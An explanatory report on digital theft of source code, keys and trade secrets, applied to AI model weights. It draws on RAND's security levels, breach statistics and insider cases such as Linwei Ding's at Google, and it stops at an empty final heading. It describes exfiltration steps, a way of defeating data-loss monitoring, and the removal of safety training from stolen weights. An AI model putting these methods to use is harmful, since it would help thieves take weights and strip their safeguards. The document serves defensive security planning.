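# How source code, cryptographic keys and trade secrets have been stolen, and what the record implies for AI model weights

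## What is stolen and the steps of a theft

Digital theft means copying valuable information without its owner's permission. The owner normally keeps the original, so they may not discover the theft for months, or ever. Thieves have taken source code, cryptographic keys and trade secrets this way for decades. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are now a target too, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker. There is little public record of stolen weights, so most of the evidence on how a thief would get them comes from thefts of the older assets.

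### Four assets

Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer turns into a working program. A thief can search it for flaws to exploit or for passwords that developers left in it, and a competitor can reuse it.

A cryptographic key is a secret number used to decrypt data or digitally sign messages and software. Checking a signature confirms only that it was made with the right key, so a thief's signature made with the stolen key also passes.

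Trade-secret documents hold designs, recipes, test results and similar know-how. US law protects such information if it has value because competitors do not know it and if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Code and weights can also meet that test, so the legal category is wider than the documents meant here. For AI developers, the equivalent know-how is what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these can be shared in a few sentences of ordinary conversation, which a firewall cannot prevent.

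Model weights are the product of all the spending on training. The standard work on protecting them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND. It covers frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

| Asset | Typical size | Copies | People with access | Can the owner revoke it? | What a thief needs to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
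| Source code | Megabytes to gigabytes | Many, often one on each developer's machine | Often most of the engineers | No, though the owner can fix flaws and change any passwords in it | Programmers who can make sense of it |
| Cryptographic key | A few kilobytes at most | Ideally one, in a dedicated device; often more in practice | Few people, but sometimes many programs | Yes, though not what the thief has already read or signed | A way to reach the data or systems where the key works |
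| Trade-secret documents | Kilobytes to gigabytes | Many, in e-mail, shared drives and laptops | From one small team to whole departments and suppliers | No, though a court can forbid their use | Often a factory, materials and skilled staff |
| Model weights | Up to terabytes | Several, mostly on servers | Varies by developer | No | Computers to run the model, and its architecture |

RAND thinks a thief might work out a model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, from the structure of the weights.

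The entry for copies of weights makes them look easier to protect than they are. RAND counts five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations run by a separate organisation on its own premises. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to move them back into data centres.

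RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Sella Nevo, the lead author, argued for small numbers in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. If a chief executive has 50 employees with full access and is 98% sure of each one, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves a chance of almost two in three that somebody does. The calculation shows how quickly small doubts about each employee add up, but it doesn't estimate how often staff really steal, because the 98% is invented and the calculation assumes that each employee decides independently. Developers can avoid part of the problem because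 most people who work with a model need to use the weights but not to copy them. RAND recommends software interfaces that allow the use and block the copying.

### Why stolen weights matter

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can monitor customers' requests, refuse some and close accounts. A thief with the weights can run the model on other machines without those controls. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that an attacker can also remove the refusals trained into the model itself with a little further training. The owner cannot recall the stolen copy, and the one partial remedy is a takedown request. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well such requests work. They might hamper a thief who has to rent machines,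 but not a state with its own data centres.

The thief also avoids paying to train the model, which is most of the expense. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model. Those prices are from 2023 and 2024 and have surely changed, but the weights are worth stealing because training a model costs so much more than running it.

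Stolen weights may lose value when a better model comes out within months, but Nevo argues that this depends on what the thief wants. A country trying to keep up economically may care about the next generation, although even an older model could put it years ahead of where it would otherwise be. Someone who wants to use a dangerous capability to do harm has no reason to care that a newer model exists elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare stolen weights with stolen know-how. Weights give "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a training method is useless without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief who has those can apply the method to successive generations of models, which may make it worth more than any single set of weights.

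### The steps of a theft

Larkfield is an invented AI company with 200 staff and one valuable model. An engineer there gets an e-mail that seems to come from the firm's payroll provider, with a link to an imitation of Larkfield's login page. She types in her password and approves the prompt on her phone. The thief relays both to the real page as she does so and is now logged in as her. This first foothold is called *initial access*. Her account gives the thief access to her mail, the company chat and some source code, but not to the model's weights.

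So the thief needs *wider access*. After a week of reading old chat messages, the thief finds one in which a colleague pasted the password for an account that runs automatic jobs on Larkfield's servers. With that password, the thief has done three things that ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists separately: stealing account names and passwords ("credential access"), gaining higher permissions ("privilege escalation") and moving through the victim's systems ("lateral movement").

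*Finding the asset* comes next and can take a while, because an outsider does not know where anything is. The thief searches the internal wiki, lists the storage folders that the server account can open, and eventually finds a setup guide for new staff that gives the exact location of the weights.

The next step is *exfiltration*, or moving the data out. According to ATT&CK's description, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, attackers often compress and encrypt the data to make its removal less noticeable, and may limit the size of each transfer. The Larkfield thief cuts the files into pieces and sends a few each night to a rented cloud account. Weights are far larger than a cryptographic key, which would fit in a text message, so this step gives Larkfield its best remaining chance of noticing the theft.

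The last step is *use*. The thief loads the files onto rented machines and runs the model, or sells the copy to someone who will.

A thief can fail at any of these points, so initial access does not always lead to a stolen asset. Even in a confirmed breach, the thief may not have taken the asset they wanted. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a large yearly compilation of security incidents, counts an incident as a breach only if data demonstrably reached an unauthorised party. By that definition, Larkfield had a breach as soon as the thief read the engineer's chat messages, and it would still have had one if the thief had never taken the weights.

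An employee can skip the early steps of a theft. If Larkfield's research staff can open the folder with the weights, a thief among them doesn't need a fake login page, a pasted password or a search, and only has to copy the weights and use them.

### Route and attacker

The story does not establish who robbed Larkfield. A teenager, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could have sent that e-mail. If one newspaper reported a phishing attack (phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain access) and another reported an attack by a state actor, both could be right, because one report would describe how the thief got in and the other who the thief was.

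People who record incidents keep these answers in separate columns. Verizon uses a scheme called VERIS, which, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, records four things: whose actions affected the asset (the actor), what those actions were, which asset they affected, and how they affected it. For Larkfield, the actor is an outsider of unknown type. The actions are "social", for the deceptive e-mail, then "hacking", for the use of the stolen passwords. The asset is a file server, and the effect is a loss of confidentiality.

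The attacker and the route can change independently. The intelligence service could have bribed the engineer instead of sending the e-mail, which would have made an insider the route. Or a gang could have sent the same e-mail in the hope of a ransom. The distinction matters when deciding how to spend the security budget. A login method that defeats imitation pages stops the e-mail attack no matter who is behind it. Larkfield can use the attacker's identity to judge how long the attempts are likely to go on and what the attacker has the resources to try after the e-mail fails.

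Two complications recur in real cases. First, attackers usually use more than one route together, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The Larkfield thief, for example, needed both a deceived engineer and an exposed password. When a report names a single route, it is often only the one used to gain initial access. Second, an insider is both a person and a means of access. VERIS handles this by recording the employee under "actor" and the abuse of legitimate access under "action", as "misuse". When a government recruits an employee, it is clearest to describe the government as the attacker and the employee as its route.

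### RAND's scales for attacks and defences

The label "state actor" is also a poor guide to how strong an attack will be, since governments run cheap operations as well as expensive ones. RAND therefore graded operations regardless of who runs them. After interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, it defined five classes of operational capacity (OC), each with a rough limit on people, time and money. It then defined five security levels (SL) for the systems that hold weights, each meant to withstand operations of the same-numbered class, so SL3 is meant to withstand OC3.

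| | Operational capacity (OC) | Security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempt: one person with limited security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| 3 | Crime syndicate: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million. Or an insider with much less money and skill but real access | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
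| 4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them | Likely stops most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a top cyber power: 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The class names are only examples, and RAND's definition applies where a name and a definition conflict. Each class also includes everything the classes below it can do, so an OC5 operation may begin with a fake payroll e-mail. RAND estimates that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Budget ceilings rise unevenly between classes, and the hundredfold increase from OC4 to OC5 makes falling one level short a bigger gap than it sounds.

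RAND's third class, OC3, groups criminal gangs with disloyal employees because defending against either costs about the same. RAND acknowledges that the measures required overlap only partly, so a developer could be well protected against one group and highly vulnerable to the other.

The claims in the right-hand column get weaker further down the table, from "likely stops" to "could plausibly claim to stop most", which reflects disagreement among RAND's experts. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their opinions on the top levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the evidence clearly rules out the most relaxed view, which is that standard industry practice is enough against states. Nevo also said that the most fatalistic view is slightly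 overstated, because there are secrets that states are known to have wanted and failed to get. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach for the time being. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for reaching it.

The budgets in the middle column are probably the most outdated part of the table. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Washington think tank IFP, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers who have few resources. If that is right, an operation that took ten professionals and $1 million when RAND drew up the scale may now take fewer people and less money.

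## What breach statistics say and what they miss

Two widely used annual reports count how intruders get into organisations, and the 2026 editions of both rank software flaws first, at just under a third of cases. A company with something rare to protect shouldn't adopt that ranking as its own, because it depends on how the two publishers collect and sort their cases and leaves out thefts that never reach them.

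### Two ways of collecting cases

Verizon pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and cyber insurers, and adds publicly disclosed incidents and its own investigations. Its 2026 report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and contains more than 31,000 incidents, of which over 22,000 were confirmed breaches, at organisations in 145 countries.

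Mandiant is a Google-owned security company that organisations call in after an attack. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) counts only the targeted attacks that Mandiant itself investigated during 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of work. The company therefore knows its cases well, whereas Verizon admits that it often lacks the details of an incident. But the figures include a victim only if it noticed or heard of a problem and then called Mandiant in.

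The table gives the figures for initial access. It also includes Mandiant's separate figures for attacks on cloud systems, which are computers and software that the victim rents from a provider.

| Route | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing by message | 16% | 6% (e-mail) | 15% (e-mail) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
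| Live deception | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice phishing) | 23% (voice phishing) |
| Access passed on by an earlier intruder | Not listed | 10% | Not listed |
| Compromised or malicious websites | Not listed | 8% | Not listed |
| Insiders | Left out | 6% | 14% |
| Third parties | Counted separately (48% of breaches) | 5% | 17% |

Verizon uses "pretexting" to mean persuading the victim with an invented story in real time, often by phone but sometimes by text or e-mail. Mandiant's 11% covers only voice phishing, so quoting it as the share for all phishing leaves out the e-mail cases.

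Verizon's column adds up to 66% because it shows only some routes. It also leaves out every breach that came from an employee's mistake or an insider's misuse of access, so it can't show how often insiders steal. Verizon counts misuse separately, at just under 4% of all breaches. In 60% of those, the motive was convenience, as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Mandiant includes insiders in its ranking, but most of them were North Korean IT workers who took jobs under false or stolen identities. Neither group much resembles an engineer who copies a design for a competitor.

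Verizon and Mandiant report nearly identical figures for flaws, but their collections are very different. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, features in 48% of Verizon's breaches and 13% of Mandiant's investigations. This difference has a limited effect on the figures for flaws, which account for 27% of Mandiant's ransomware cases and 32% of its cases overall. It matters much more for what Mandiant calls prior compromise, in which one group breaks in and another uses the access, because this accounts for 30% of ransomware cases but only 10% of all cases.

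The ranking changes most when the target is in the cloud, where voice phishing leads and the share for software flaws drops from 32% to 6%. Verizon traces many of the prominent cloud breaches of 2025 to logins that didn't require a second factor, credentials that nobody had replaced in time, and accounts with more permissions than they needed. This may explain the change, since a thief who can log in doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 59% of its cloud cases, compared with 40% of all its cases. A company that keeps its valuable data in the cloud would do better to start from the cloud column than from either of the others.

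### What changed in a year

According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), credential abuse is no longer the most common way attackers gain initial access, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. Its share fell from 22% to 13%, while the share for exploited software flaws rose from 20% to 31%.

Part of that fall comes from a change in how Verizon classifies breaches. In 2026 it began to list pretexting as a separate route. A caller who poses as IT support and persuades an employee to reveal a password has used both pretexting and a stolen credential, and Verizon counts such a case under the earliest step it can identify. Some cases that it would previously have counted as credential abuse therefore moved to the new category. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have stood at 16% without the change, so reclassification explains three of the nine points.

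That six-point drop may be real. Mandiant also reports a decline, with stolen credentials falling from 16% to 9% of its cases. But Mandiant refined its categories too, to separate live deception from messages sent in bulk, and that change could explain some of its decline. Verizon still finds credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other route it compares in this way. Many thieves get in by other means and use stolen credentials afterwards, as the Larkfield thief did with the pasted server password.

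The rise in flaws is partly due to companies having more to fix and fixing a smaller share of it. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws on a US government list of those attackers are known to use. The share of these flaws that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26% in a year, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

But the sample changed as well. Verizon took on more contributors and collected more cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Such a campaign can use one flaw in a popular product to attack many companies, and each victim counts as a separate case of flaw exploitation. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) showed a similar effect earlier, when the exploitation of flaws almost tripled. Verizon linked that jump to MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and to similar zero-days, which are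 flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. A few newly discovered flaws can therefore change a whole year's statistics without changing the risk to a company that never used the affected products.

AI does not explain the rise. Help Net Security points out that Verizon's data end before the surge in AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The share of break-ins that exploit such flaws may well be higher now.

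### What the thieves took

Verizon also records the type of data in each breach. Internal data is the most common at 67%, followed by credentials at 28% and personal data at 23%. "Internal" mostly means e-mails, plans and reports, so it could cover either a product plan worth millions or the minutes of a staff meeting.

The category closest to valuable know-how is "secrets", which in the VERIS scheme means trade secrets, while passwords count as credentials. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts secrets at under 10% of the compromised data in the 2024 edition. ASIS International (2025) gives 12% for the 2025 edition.

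Verizon breaks the 2026 figure down by kind of breach. Secrets appear in 13% of "system intrusions", its name for elaborate break-ins that combine hacking and malware, 31% of breaches that rely on deceiving people, and 27% of breaches that involve insider misuse. If these shares hold for all the breaches in each group, intrusions account for about 1,800 thefts of secrets, deception for about 1,200 and insiders for about 200. Intrusions outnumber deception cases by 3.6 to 1 overall, but by only 1.5 to 1 where thieves took secrets. The estimate is rough because Verizon does not know the type of data in every case, but it suggests that deception matters more in the theft of trade secrets than its share of all breaches implies.

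Ransomware probably accounts for much of the difference. It appears in 77% of Verizon's system intrusions, and a ransomware gang can extort a wholesaler as readily as a chip designer. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that in wholesale trade, every breach with a known motive was financially motivated, and the thieves mostly took internal data and credentials. In utilities, 71% of breaches had espionage as a motive, and secrets were stolen in 68%. Small and medium-sized businesses, where the motive was again always financial, accounted for more than 7,000 of the 22,000 breaches. The ranking for all breaches therefore mostly describes what works against ordinary companies, for thieves who will take anything they can sell or hold to ransom.

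Comparisons between years need the same caution. The share of breaches involving personal data fell from nearly 60% in the 2024 edition to 32% in 2025 and 23% in 2026. Much of that fall could reflect a smaller share of employee mistakes, such as misaddressed letters and badly configured databases, rather than a change in what thieves want. Nearly all such mistakes expose personal data, and they shrank from 25% of Verizon's breaches to 12% and then 8% over the same three editions.

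Source code is harder to find in the figures. It tops one of Verizon's lists, but that list counts material that employees submitted to AI tools their employers had not approved, so it measures leaks rather than theft. Mandiant describes several cases in which attackers targeted code repositories and searched them for credentials and keys that would get them further into the victim's systems. A simple count of stolen code would mix these cases with thefts by people who wanted the program itself. Records organized around a stolen asset, such as those of trade-secret lawsuits and cryptocurrency thefts, are better for studying valuable assets, although they have their own biases.

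### One theft under several headings

If the Larkfield thief didn't send the fake payroll e-mail, he could instead get in through an unpatched flaw in the remote-access program that the firm bought from another company. He could then find the password for the server account and use it to copy the weights. Under Verizon's scheme, the flaw would count as the initial access. The case would also be among the 39% of breaches with credential abuse, because he used the password, and the 48% with third-party involvement, because another company made the software. Since one theft can count toward all three figures, they aren't shares of a whole, and they add up to 118%.

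The third-party category is especially broad. Verizon counts a breach as third-party if the thief used a flaw or a hidden back door in a supplier's product, took data that a supplier was storing, or came in through a supplier's connection or credentials. Most breaches that exploit a software flaw qualify, because companies mostly run software that somebody else wrote. Third-party involvement rose from 30% to 48% in a year, and part of that rise is probably the increase in flaw exploitation counted a second time.

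Mandiant defines third-party compromise more narrowly, as an attacker gaining a foothold in one organisation and using it to reach another, and it classifies tampered software as "other". This helps explain why the third-party share is 48% in one report and 5% in the other. A company that knew only the 48% figure might spend heavily on vetting its contractors, when faster patching would have stopped many of the breaches included in that figure.

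Real cases can be as complicated as the invented one. Verizon describes a campaign against users of Drift, a sales tool made by Salesloft. Attackers obtained digital tokens that let Drift into its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a separate company that stored their data, and used the tokens to copy that data. The attackers thus got in through one supplier, took data held by another, and used the tokens as stolen credentials. Verizon finds that breaches increasingly combine several kinds of third-party involvement.

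Mandiant assigns each case a single route to avoid double counting, but this hides the other steps. In its "stolen credentials" cases, the first evidence is typically an intruder logging on with a valid password. The intruder may have bought that password from a criminal who collected it with malware, or found it in a leaked database. In "prior compromise" cases, Mandiant records that there was an earlier intruder, but not how that intruder got in. In the 19% of Mandiant's cases with these two labels, the original route may be an earlier step that the ranking doesn't show.

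Blocking any one of the steps might have stopped the Larkfield theft, so a measure against stolen passwords can help prevent even breaches that the initial-access figures attribute to flaws.

### Thefts that nobody counts

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a breach appears in the data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, a contributor has access to the record, and the record meets Verizon's quality rules. The 48% figure for ransomware is therefore its share of the breaches in the data, not a company's chance of suffering a ransomware attack.

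Verizon gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point for its breach figures, but that margin covers only chance variation in the sample. It does not account for breaches that the victims never discovered, or for classified ones, which Verizon acknowledges are less likely to enter its collection. A larger sample would shrink the margin without correcting for these omissions.

Thefts by extortionists come to light much more easily than thefts by spies, because extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid and spies gain nothing by making contact. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Ransomware gangs even advertise attacks that never happened, which Verizon suspects may account for many entries on their public lists of victims. Verizon also acknowledges that its data may overrepresent ransomware because so many cases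 are available to collect.

Many victims do not discover intrusions on their own. Across all of Mandiant's investigations, 52% of organisations found the first evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outsider such as the police or a security company, and 14% heard from the attacker. Without being told, nearly half might have stayed unaware for longer, and other organisations have presumably had intruders without noticing or being told.

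Even when a victim discovers a quiet theft, they may not learn how the intruders got in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes intrusions with a stealthy back door called BRICKSTORM that went undetected for 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of the break-in has usually been deleted by the time investigators arrive. Mandiant calculates its percentages only from cases in which it could identify the entry route, so its ranking of routes leaves out these long, stealthy intrusions, the kind that the owner of a prized asset has most reason to fear.

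Insiders are also easy to miss because they often open files they are allowed to open. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of departing employees who had access to the most sensitive data, and reports that this simple check has caught numerous breaches. The recorded number of insider thefts must therefore depend partly on how many employers check. Verizon attributes some of the recent fall in recorded misuse to changes in its contributors and in how well they can detect it.

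A calculation with invented numbers shows how much detection can matter. Suppose that the record for some prized asset holds 30 thefts by insiders acting for themselves and 10 by outside hackers working for states. Suppose also that victims discover 60% of the insider thefts but only 10% of the state thefts. Dividing each recorded number by its detection rate gives an estimate of the true number:

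- Insiders: 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 thefts
- State hackers: 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 thefts

Only 40 of the 150 thefts came to light. Insiders committed three times as many of those 40 as the state hackers did, but the state hackers committed twice as many as insiders across all 150.

The ranking depends on the detection rate, which nobody can observe directly. If victims discovered 20% of the state thefts instead of 10%, the estimate would fall to 50 and the two groups would tie. At 30%, it would be about 33 and insiders would lead again. Small counts would make the estimate uncertain even if we knew the detection rate exactly. With 100 real thefts and an independent 10% chance of discovering each one, the record would usually hold between 4 and 16, giving estimates from 40 to 160.

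The correction also fails when no case has surfaced, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. An empty record is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a new kind of asset. If thieves had stolen it five times, with a 10% chance of discovery each time, there would be a 59% chance that all five thefts had gone undiscovered.

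## Insiders who copy what they can already open

Insiders account for only a few percent of the cases in Verizon's and Mandiant's reports, yet in most US lawsuits over stolen trade secrets the alleged thief is an employee or a business partner. Insiders are also hard to stop, because most defences are meant to keep outsiders out.

Patched software and phishing-resistant logins would not stop a Larkfield researcher from taking the weights, because she logs in as herself and is already allowed to open them. Larkfield can let fewer people open the folder, or it can try to detect copies going somewhere they shouldn't. Detection is hard because engineers take notes, paste text into messages and move files between machines all day as part of their job, so the security team has to find one malicious transfer among a great many ordinary ones.

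### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft of this kind from an AI developer is that by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which set out the final charges, Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres and was authorised to read confidential documents about them. The documents he took described Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the systems it builds from purchased graphics chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They contained know-how for training and running large models, but none of the charges concerns model weights.

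According to the indictment, Google had guards, badge-controlled doors, two-factor login and software that monitored data leaving the network. Google also had an alarm, the "Impossible Location Signal", that was supposed to go off if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

Ding avoided the monitoring with a method that needed no technical skill. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal site into Apple Notes on his work laptop, exported the notes as PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained at trial why this worked, according to The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy. The monitoring software checked for identifying details such as a document's author or the internal folder it came from, and pasting the contents into a note removed them.

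Ding began the uploads on 21 May 2022 with 129 files. He had uploaded nearly 600 documents by the end of July, and he continued until May 2023. In May 2022 he also had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, which soon offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He accepted without telling Google. In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build AI computing clusters in China. That November, while still a Google employee, he told investors from a stage in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system.

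While Ding was in China, his intern at Google swiped his badge to make it look as if he was at the office. The indictment dates three of the swipes to 4, 6 and 8 December 2023. The location alarm was built to catch a badge in California and a laptop in China, but according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that Ding hadn't told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that people often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring staff to return to the office.

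Google did catch one upload. On 2 December 2023 Ding sent 66 files to a second personal account, and some of them contained information about Google staff, which made the security team suspect he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video six days later. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later someone outside the company told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google then searched his activity records and found the earlier uploads. By then he had resigned and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

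Google's witnesses blamed the failure on the volume of data. Each day, one system recorded about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded 6 million events. Even a hypothetical error rate of one in 100,000 events would make that software produce 60 false alarms a day, or about 22,000 a year. The volume is a fair excuse for missing the first uploads, but a poor one for December, when Google already had a suspect and the records that would incriminate him, and accepted his signature instead of searching them. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific".

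### How much Ding took

Reports of the case give figures ranging from 105 documents to 14,000 files. Most are compatible because they count different things. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the first set of charges, gives the lowest count of uploaded files, and Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the most exact count.

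| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files he uploaded, as first charged in March 2024 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| More than 1,000 files | The same uploads, as charged in February 2025 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | All the documents he transferred in 2022 and 2023, by the government's count after the trial | Courthouse News |
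| 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors said contained trade secrets | The Wire China |
| 66 files | The separate upload in December 2023 | The Wire China |

The 2,425 pages came from 105 documents, which prosecutors sorted into seven categories and charged as seven thefts. The secrets made up about 8% of the documents copied and 17% of the pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives a figure of 14,000 files, which is almost certainly a mistake for 14,000 pages.

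The documents' value is much harder to establish. Ding's lawyers compared them to single pieces of a puzzle and pointed out that Google had published much of the technology in patents. An expert witness for the defence found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors answered that the documents would have let Ding skip large parts of the design process. Both sides could be right, since the documents might save a competent team with money and chips a lot of time but be useless to anyone else. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the documents to anyone, or even that he opened them after uploading them to his personal account.

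The defence also argued that Google had not kept the material secret, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). According to the indictment, however, only staff whose duties required it had access to the charged secrets. The jury convicted Ding, so it must have accepted that Google took reasonable steps to protect them, but a security team would want a higher standard than the law requires. Sella Nevo's calculation for 50 trusted employees can be repeated with the defence's number. If Google could be 99.999% sure that each of 160,000 people would not leak a document, the chance that none of them did would be about 20%.

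### Which convictions stood

On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Both crimes involve stealing a trade secret, but economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

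On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and left the seven theft counts in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage counts failed because Ding had finished uploading the trade secrets by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state customers came from that autumn, when he courted state-owned companies and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December, but the judge told them they hadn't presented that download to the jury as a theft.

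MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's ruling, which found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. By late 2023 he had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". If the attacker is recorded separately from the route, Ding belongs with insiders acting for themselves. Anyone who relies on the January 2026 announcement would wrongly count his case as a state operation.

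On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day. The maximum was ten years for each theft. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine of $2,500, although Business Today (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

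Anthony Levandowski, a Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars and left for a venture that Uber bought, pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* records an 18-month sentence, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Penalties of this size may do little to deter an engineer who expects to found a company worth millions.

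### Other ways of taking a copy

Ding took his documents gradually over a year, whereas Xuechen Li, an early engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, allegedly took his shortly before leaving for OpenAI. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, xAI accused Li of copying confidential material from his work laptop to a personal account after accepting the OpenAI job and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. The company alleged that he renamed and compressed files and deleted records to hide the copying, and that he admitted taking the files when confronted. A judge soon barred him temporarily from working on generative AI at OpenAI. By xAI's account, it discovered the copying by reviewing its logs about two weeks after he resigned. If so, its monitoring worked better than Google's, but still detected the copying too late to stop the files from leaving the company.

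Monitoring software may not detect a thief who photographs a screen. Taiwanese prosecutors described that method in August 2025, when they charged three people with stealing secrets of the 2-nanometre manufacturing process from TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. One of them had left TSMC for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking machines. Prosecutors said that he persuaded former colleagues still at TSMC to show him confidential material, which he photographed so that his new employer could improve its etching machines and win orders. Closing a departing employee's account does not prevent this kind of theft, because former colleagues who still have access can show him the material.

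In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI engineer allegedly tried to record conversations instead of copying files. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) gives the FBI's account. On 30 September the company found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The company then installed a camera, which filmed the engineer entering the room and checking behind the television. The FBI says he had no authority to enter that room and had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. Police arrested him on 9 October on a charge of intercepting oral communications, and OpenAI fired him. He first appeared in court on 13 October and has since pleaded not guilty.

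The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings, and OpenAI has found no sign that he took weights, source code or customer data. The alleged target still makes sense because some algorithmic insights fit into a few sentences of conversation, so a thief who can record the right meeting may not need the files. Employees also have physical access as well as accounts. His job allegedly let him into the building, where he allegedly exceeded his permissions.

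### What the court records count

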